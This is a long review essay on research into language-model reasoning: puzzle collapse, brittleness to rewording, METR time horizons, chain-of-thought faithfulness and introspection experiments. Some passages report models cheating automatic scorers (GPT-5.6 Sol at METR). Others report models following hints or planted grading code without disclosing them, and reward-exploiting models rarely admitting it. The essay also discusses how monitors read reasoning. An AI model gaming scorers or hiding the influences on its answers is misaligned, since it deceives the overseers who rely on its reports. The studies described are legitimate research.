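The reasoning models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek's model could each be compared with a version that wrote no long chain of thought. These versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves respectively.

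Accumulated error is enough to explain a fall to zero accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine.

Some of Apple's other results do not fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before the 50th move with twelve. Near the point of collapse, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models only had to carry it out, but they still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

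Claude also solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the training data may include few of them. In that case, the cause of the failure would be the puzzle's unfamiliar structure rather than the length of its solution. This explanation remains a guess, because nobody outside the companies can count the examples in the training data.

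Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. The clearest objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat has three seats. Apple had included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. A move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit allows full solutions for at most 12 or 13 disks. The limit cannot explain failures at eight disks, as Lawsen acknowledged, but some models stopped before reaching it. One model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm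 success rate.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the lists of moves went wrong long before they could have run out of space. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed. Standard programs for solving the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, so a model can write one from memory.

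Apple's argument is stronger on output length, but Lawsen's is stronger on River Crossing. A model that writes the right program has the rule available in some form, but in the experiments it could not apply that rule step by step several hundred times. Many people would fail at that too. Neither paper measured how often adults write out 255 moves without a mistake, so the collapse does not show a gap between models and people.

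### Later tests of the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long outputs by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the last one reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working in dialogue did worse. They struggled from four disks on and often moved disks legally back and forth without getting closer to a solution. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found a limit of seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, and none of the outputs in its trials were cut short.

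The results for River Crossing were different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with two-seat boats, although most of the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs in such a boat. It struggled with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty in this puzzle, because a long crossing may only repeat one safe pattern, while almost every move in a short one may lead to a dead end.

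The evidence from newer models is more favourable. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeeded at its block-stacking problems, and that Gemini 3.0 Pro's chains of thought grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. Apple's researchers had seen chains shrink on the hardest puzzles and suspected a basic limit on how reasoning models scale. The Gemini result suggests that this shrinking may instead be specific to certain models.

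### More steps of the same kind

Multiplying a three-digit number by an eight-digit one takes the same skill as multiplying two two-digit numbers, applied more often. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call each application a hop and study problems that need more hops than the examples in training. Their seven tasks include multiplication, joining the last letters of words, counting objects and two programming exercises. They replaced the names and numbers with random ones to make recall less likely.

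Accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops rose, and most errors were of a few types. In one task, the model must determine whether a count is odd or even after a series of actions described in ordinary language. With 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors by the small model Qwen2.5-7B came from recalling the wrong name. The formula for accumulated error assigns every step the same risk, but here one kind of operation caused most of the errors.

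Li and colleagues then examined the networks' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Where errors occurred, some heads were strengthening the correct answer while others strengthened a wrong one. Switching off a single harmful head often restored the correct answer. When the researchers gave a program the exact location of every error so that it could switch off heads only there, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over the seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. A version that had to detect likely errors itself raised accuracy by 6.8 points. So in many of these failures, the network had already computed the right answer, but a competing signal overrode it.

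All four models in the study were small open ones: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3. The results help explain how such failures arise, but do not show whether a frontier model fails in the same way, or at what number of hops.

### The same question in other words

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how models respond when a question is reworded but its correct answer stays the same. They altered questions from eight existing benchmarks, in subjects such as general knowledge, science, logic and programming, in four ways: introducing typos and spacing errors, padding the prompt with stray characters such as quotation marks, adding context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and having GPT-4o paraphrase the question. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, and three experts checked samples of those most likely to damage the meaning.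 In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the information needed to answer it.

The table shows how much accuracy four of the eight models lost, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the change in its group that lowered accuracy the most.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
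| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding affected larger models much less than smaller ones, but typos and spacing errors lowered every model's score by several points. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about two points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in each model's results into question difficulty and brittleness. Variation counts as difficulty when a model gets every version of a question right or every version wrong, and as brittleness when it gets some versions right and others wrong. Brittleness made up as much as half of the total for some models. This is an upper limit, because each version ran only once and a model can give different answers to the same text. A single change of wording also altered the ranking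 of the models in 63% of cases, though small changes easily reorder models whose scores are close.

These figures probably overstate the problem for reasoning models in normal use. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which Romanou and colleagues say makes its results a lower bound, and the multiple-choice prompts asked for the letter of the answer. Reporting the worst change in each group also exaggerates the typical loss. Still, a two-point fall from typos is large when developers advertise gains of that size. The human experts judged the meaning of the questions but did not take the tests, so their work doesn't show how much typos would lower a person's score.

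### Sorting the failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys this research and sorts the failures by scope into three kinds. Robustness failures occur when a model does well on a task but worse on minor variations of it, as in Brittlebench. Fundamental failures come from the design or training of language models and affect many tasks, while limitations are specific to a particular domain, such as inferring what other people believe. The survey separately sorts reasoning into embodied reasoning, which needs physical interaction; informal judgment; and formal work with logic, mathematics or code.

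The categories overlap, and the survey traces many robustness failures to fundamental ones. The working memory failures it describes, for example, may help explain why models struggle with long puzzles. Old information disrupts the recall of newer updates far more in language models than in people. In the Tower of Hanoi, every move makes an earlier position obsolete, but the old positions remain in the text the model reads.

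Song and colleagues report that models, like people, are also swayed by the order of information and by differences in wording that don't change the logic, partly because the models' training data includes human writing with these biases. Sensitivity to wording is therefore poor evidence that models reason differently from people, though sensitivity to a stray space may be better evidence.

Many of the studies in the survey tested GPT-4 or other models that have since been replaced, so failures the survey calls fundamental may already be rare. The newer experiments don't cover GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of autumn 2026 either. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in Brittlebench, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Tower of Hanoi retests, and Gemini 3.0 Pro in the block-stacking study. METR has kept up with new models more closely, and it also timed people on the same tasks.

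### How METR fits a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model itself may work much faster, so one with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks related to software engineering, each with an automatic scorer. Professional engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. For the 29% of tasks without usable measurements, METR relied on an expert's estimate. The AI system then attempts each task several times without human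 help.

METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the system's probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each system. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and each doubling of the task's length lowers it by β. This logarithm is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are four to one.

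A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own trial with video-understanding tasks, where the connection was weak, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work.

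### The gap between 50% and 80%

On its older suite, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considered the simplest model of how failures arise, in which a system has the same chance of failing in every minute a human would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure.

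METR's two figures are enough to reconstruct the fitted curve. Between them, task length doubles 3.42 times and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third.

| Human time for the task | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 578 minutes | 40% | 25% |
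| 1,156 minutes | 31% | 6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon suggests, and more reliable on very long ones. It failed about one in five tasks that would take a skilled person half an hour. The 80% horizon is a better guide for work that has to be dependable, though even an 80% success rate would be too low for most jobs. The 2025 paper did not have enough data to estimate horizons at a 95% success rate.

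In METR's 2025 paper, 80% horizons were already four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and both doubled about every seven months. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, close to the ratio a constant failure rate would produce. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was five times as long, but its 80% horizon was only a third longer. This comparison is rough, because METR changed its method in March 2026 and 80% horizons are sensitive to the choice of statistical model.

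Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the curve exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ the shape. A κ of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower κ means that success falls off more slowly on long tasks. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. With these values, if tasks were ten times as long as those each group completes half the time, people would still complete about 20% of them, and models between 0.4% and 6%.

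Zhao shows that the curve cannot establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose half the tasks have a constant failure rate of 1% per minute and the other half 10%. The success rate will be about 64% on ten-minute tasks, 48% at twenty minutes, 40% at thirty and 34% at forty. Each extra ten minutes lowers the success rate by less, although the failure rate within each task never changes.

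Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these explanations. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task with the same failure rate. Zhao compared these probabilities in METR's data. In the original release, the five frontier models succeeded in both runs of the shorter task more often than a constant or declining failure rate would allow, given several assumptions that the data cannot verify. The result for the newer suite depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao concludes that either the failure rate rises during a task or human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

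Nguyen and Fithian's count makes the second explanation plausible. If every run were an independent draw from METR's fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. This suggests that a system can usually either do a particular task every time or not at all. Random slips that build up over a long task would give more mixed results. Claude Opus 4.5's failures on half-hour tasks probably depended more on the particular tasks than on chance errors.

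### The end of the scale

METR's public chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model added in May 2026. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours" and, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. METR can locate a 50% horizon only if the system fails enough tasks, and a strong system fails few of them. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that the suite can easily be extended, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with the time people need, as it has so far.

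METR faced a further problem in June 2026, when its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. A system cheats when it gets the automatic scorer to record a success without doing the task as intended. Counting those runs as successes raises the estimated horizon, and counting them as failures lowers it. Excluding them also distorts the estimate if the system cheats mainly on tasks it cannot otherwise do. None of these choices shows whether the model could have completed those tasks without cheating.

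## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Reinforcement learning on checked answers does not reward a chain of thought for being a true account of how the model reached its answer, though the chain reads like one and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, the share was 38%.

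### Plausible, useful and faithful

An explanation is plausible if readers find it coherent and convincing. It is useful if writing it helps the model reach the answer, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. An explanation can have any of these properties without the others.

Suppose a model answers a medical question by copying a professor's opinion from the prompt, then lists clinical reasons for the same choice. The reasons are plausible but unfaithful, and they did not help the model reach its answer, because the professor's opinion had already settled it. If the model instead wrote "I chose B because the professor did", the explanation would be faithful, but it would still not have helped the model reach its answer, and few doctors would accept it as a reason.

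Text can also help a model without making sense to a reader. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) cites work by Pfau and colleagues, who trained models to use dummy tokens as intermediate steps, and by Stechly and colleagues, whose models reasoned successfully with invalid steps.

### The hint test

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a complete record of what produced an answer. The hint test addresses this by introducing a known influence. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. They then repeat the question with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint was probably the reason, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

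In an example with invented counts, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions without hints and then again with them. With the hints, it keeps its original answer on 700 questions, switches to the hinted option on 240 and switches to one of the other two options on 60. The faithfulness rate covers only the 240 switches to the hinted option. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 84 of them, the rate is 84/240, or 35%.

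Some of the 240 switches to the hinted option may be chance, since models do not always give the same answer twice. The 60 stray switches average 30 for each unhinted option, so about 30 of the 240 were probably chance as well. That leaves 210 that the hint caused, and the corrected rate is 84/210, or 40%.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave models six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it followed 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a lack of space does not explain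 the omissions. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the rates a little before they levelled off. Models trained this way to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Newer models and stricter judges

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The questions came from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its rate well.

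How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed unauthorised access, but only 53.9% of those that cited a professor and 35.5% of those that cited the model's own earlier answer. A monitor would therefore be better at detecting the use of stolen answer keys than deference to the user.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice Chen's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention, and the criteria for an acknowledgement were broader. The scoring method can greatly change the result. A program that first searched for telltale phrases, and used a panel of models only for unclear cases, counted 97.3% of the chains that had followed a professor's hint as acknowledging it. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the chain depended on the hint, counted 53.9% of them.

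Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had the same problem when it reran Chen's test on thirty models in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, it found DeepSeek-R1 far more faithful than Chen had. The result was close to Chen's when the judge was Claude 3 Opus, a model from the time of the original study.

In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose what a hospital should do about an 87-year-old woman who was refusing insulin. The prompt included a snippet of supposed grading code that gave B, seeking a court-appointed guardian, as the right answer. The model's reasoning returned to the code several times but settled on C, letting her refuse. Its response chose B anyway, citing her age and isolation. Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning faithful because it cited the code, while Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because it argued against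 relying on the code. Whichever judge is right about the reasoning, the response gives a plausible explanation for choosing B but omits the most likely cause, the grading code.

Young found this difference between reasoning and response in every model. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, which seems too strong because the prompt only told the models to select an answer. Still, a user who sees only the final response misses most of the disclosures.

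The Redwood rerun also corrected a claim in Anthropic's safety reports that recent Claude models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to work. Every Claude model still followed them, though the recent ones did so less often than the older ones, particularly when the hint was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models and rarely mentioned them. Many recent models, including all the GPT and Gemini models in the test, show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, so some of the missing mentions may have been in the full text.

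All thirty models were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than a right one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Removing questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is probably because a right hint agrees with any sound reasoning the model produces, leaving no conflict to explain. If so, the usual tests, which mostly use wrong hints, overstate how open models are about shortcuts that happen to work.

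### Hints that arrive by other routes

An AI agent also reads emails, files and search results, any of which can influence it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models two-sided questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue about the reader's leanings. The cue was a plain summary or raw material such as browsing history, and it appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that matched the reader's leanings, they counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

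All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the cue was raw material, and less often when it came in a tool result than in a user message. The gap between tool results and user messages was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

These rates need some caution because some answers may have matched the cue by coincidence, in which case the chain had no influence to report. The model had two sides to choose from, and across the conditions only 43% to 58% of the answers that counted took the cued side. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only the cases in which the model had taken no firm position without a cue, but coincidental matches are still possible.

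Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test because an incomplete account of a model's computation is not necessarily false. The computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any written account has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length.

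A chain of thought can omit the hint and still describe the rest of the work accurately. But the hint test counts only cases in which the model changed its answer to match the hint, so the hint probably decided the answer. Someone asking why the model chose that answer would want to know about the hint.

### Cutting and altering the chain

Other tests change the chain and check whether the answer changes too. Young traces these to a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who tested Claude models of the time by cutting chains short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. How much the answer depended on the chain varied widely between tasks. Also in 2023, a forerunner of the hint test by Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts could change models' answers without the models mentioning the bias in their explanations. Both studies predate reasoning models.

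*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) repeats the experiment on 16 newer models by deleting one sentence at a time. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. The preprint calls the unnecessary steps "decorative", but an unnecessary step can still correctly describe what the network did. The tasks included judging whether a text is positive or negative and solving school arithmetic problems, which a strong model can often do without writing anything down. A chain may also state the same fact twice, so deleting either sentence changes nothing.

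On harder problems, a step's effect on the answer depends on its position in the chain. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point at which the text so far is enough to reproduce the model's final answer. On problems from the 2025 AIME, corrupting 20% of the numbers before that point left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the same share was corrupted after it. The later text often includes passages in which the model seems to question or recheck its answer, but these had little effect on the result.

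A partial chain of reasoning can make a model's answers worse. *Broken Chains* (2026) restricted models to a fraction of the tokens they normally used on AIME problems. Gemini solved 67% of the problems with no written reasoning but only 17% when its reasoning was cut off, so the cut-off text clearly influenced its answers.

All of these tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, but they can't show that the text includes everything that influenced the answer. A model can need every line of its written arithmetic to reach its answer and still not mention the hint that led it to choose that calculation.

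### Passing an explanation to another model

Pal and colleagues tested whether one model's written reasoning leads other models to the same answer. They took reasoning from five open models, had a separate model delete any explicit statement of the answer, and pasted the rest into the other models' reasoning. On 100 medical calculations, sharing reasoning this way raised the models' agreement from 25% to 66%.

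Some of that agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B solved 45% of the calculations without any reasoning text, but only 24% with chains from a much smaller Nvidia model. Good chains could also improve results, as when OpenThinker-7B, another small model, went from 18% on its own to 44% with chains from GPT-OSS-20B.

This shows that models can use one another's chains as instructions. It is weaker evidence that the chains capture general insights, because a chain that lacks only the last line of a calculation leaves the second model little to work out. It is not evidence that the chains are faithful, because a chain can influence a second model without describing how the first reached its answer.

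Readers' preferences also did not closely match how useful the chains were. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated chains from GPT-OSS-20B as much less clear than those from DAPO-Qwen-32B, although the five models were about equally accurate with both, at 39% with GPT-OSS-20B's chains and 38% with DAPO-Qwen-32B's. Pal and colleagues did find that people preferred chains that produced more agreement between models, but they compared only four sources of chains on ten problems.

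### How people misread reasoning texts

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a model's written reasoning it relied on. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the removed one. Eighty people with university degrees then saw four earlier sentences for each of 50 later sentences and had to pick the one whose removal had changed its meaning.

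Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. Technical education, experience with AI and time spent on the question made no significant difference. On half the questions, at least 50% of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time.

In one question, a runner does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most readers would probably choose the one that gives the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began writing about what it should find first.

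In this example, the model could still find the distance in the problem, so removing the filler sentence changed what it wrote next but not necessarily its method or its answer. Levy and colleagues showed that people are bad at predicting such changes, but someone could fail at that and still understand the solution. They also made no comparison with human writing, and readers might do little better at guessing which sentence in a colleague's notes prompted the next. Still, readers looking for the sentences that matter will tend to pick those that are essential to the argument and overlook a stock phrase that changed its direction.

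### Tasks too hard to do without writing

A model can use the hints in most of these tests, such as "the answer is B", without writing anything, so there is no reason to expect them in the chain. A long serial calculation, by contrast, has to pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues on these grounds that sufficiently difficult tasks force some of a model's reasoning into a chain that people can, by default, read, though other relevant reasoning may stay out of the text.

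METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested this in August 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose whole-number answers are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to small puzzles, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing out its reasoning, which showed when it needed to do so.

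METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either mentioned using the clue or showed every major step of working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the chain attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 to get 23. It would fail the usual test because it gives a false source for the calculation, but it passes METR's because it shows every major step.

METR found three plausibly unfaithful runs by this standard among the 21,272 in which the model could not use the clue without the chain. Under the stricter test, which requires the chain to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. So the chain nearly always showed how the model had worked out the answer, but not always where the calculation came from.

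A monitor may be able to detect that a model used a clue even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the model's output, including its reasoning, but not the clue. o3 correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning, perhaps because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a solution to support it. False alarms would still be a burden in practice. If one run in a hundred used a clue, about four in five alarms would be false.

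METR had to write an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and it acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* compares simple and complex hints on newer models. All of them followed some simple hints without disclosing it, at rates 3 to 38 percentage points above chance, and GPT-5.5 had the highest rate. With complex hints, the rate of following them without disclosure generally fell close to chance, as METR's results would suggest.

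Task difficulty is only a partial safeguard. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) points out that a model may need its chain of thought to reach an answer without needing it for the particular factor a monitor is looking for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

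## Can a model report what happens inside it?

A user can ask a model how it reached an answer, or what would have changed that answer, instead of reading its chain of thought. The model will usually reply fluently, but its reply counts as introspection only if it depends causally on the internal state it describes.

A model can answer a question about itself correctly without looking inside itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that accurately describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own structure. Similarly, a model trained on papers about hints swaying language models might use them to predict that a professor's hint would sway it, and a person who had read those papers could make the same prediction.

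### What a test has to show

A test of introspection must first show that a model's report changes when its internal state changes. Researchers can check this by altering the state while keeping the prompt the same. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, adds that the state must influence the report within the network, rather than through text the model has already written. A model that has written three sentences about the ocean could infer from them, as any reader could, that something is pushing it towards the subject.

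An accurate report may not show that a model recognised its internal state, even if that state caused the report. Suppose researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as most replies would, and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The reply is accurate, but nothing in the network had recognised the state before the word came out. Lindsey therefore prefers questions that require a further step, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought.

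The test should also show that the model can report on itself more accurately than an outside observer with the same evidence, an advantage researchers call privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard comparison, from Felix Binder and colleagues, in which two models train on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts its own behaviour in new cases better than the second does, it may be using information that the examples do not contain. If the two do equally well, the examples are enough to explain the first model's success.

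Binder's team found in 2024 that trained models predicted their own outputs better than other models could predict them. A model could do this by silently working out its answer and then reporting some feature of it, such as the first letter. That would be a narrow kind of introspection, since the model could report what it was about to say without being able to report why.

### Adding 36 and 59

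In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing to follow Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The network ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other found only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the trace showed that the model had used a different one. This is probably because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many human-written explanations of carrying, while training rewarded correct sums regardless of how the network computed them.

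This case involves one small model from 2024 that answered without writing out its steps. If a reasoning model writes out the column addition first, its answer can depend on the digits it wrote, and the same explanation might then be true.

### Concept injection

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced experiments in which Lindsey put a known state into a model's network and then asked the model about it. To find the pattern of activity for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the network's activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Adding this pattern, v, at one layer with strength α changes the activity there from h to h + αv. While the pattern was being added, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what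 it was about.

A trial counts as a success only if the model gives a coherent answer that reports detecting a thought and names the right concept. The model must also report the detection before it first writes the concept's name, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the network and at the best strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, but not with one near 20%.

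The model failed in several ways. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could take over the answer completely, as when the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it after an injection of "vegetables".

Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. An injection might make the model more likely to say yes, but it did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. It might also make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming a detection would give it a way to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model that it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

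A model's ability to notice an injected concept depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept itself. The experiment also provides no way to verify the details that models add, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

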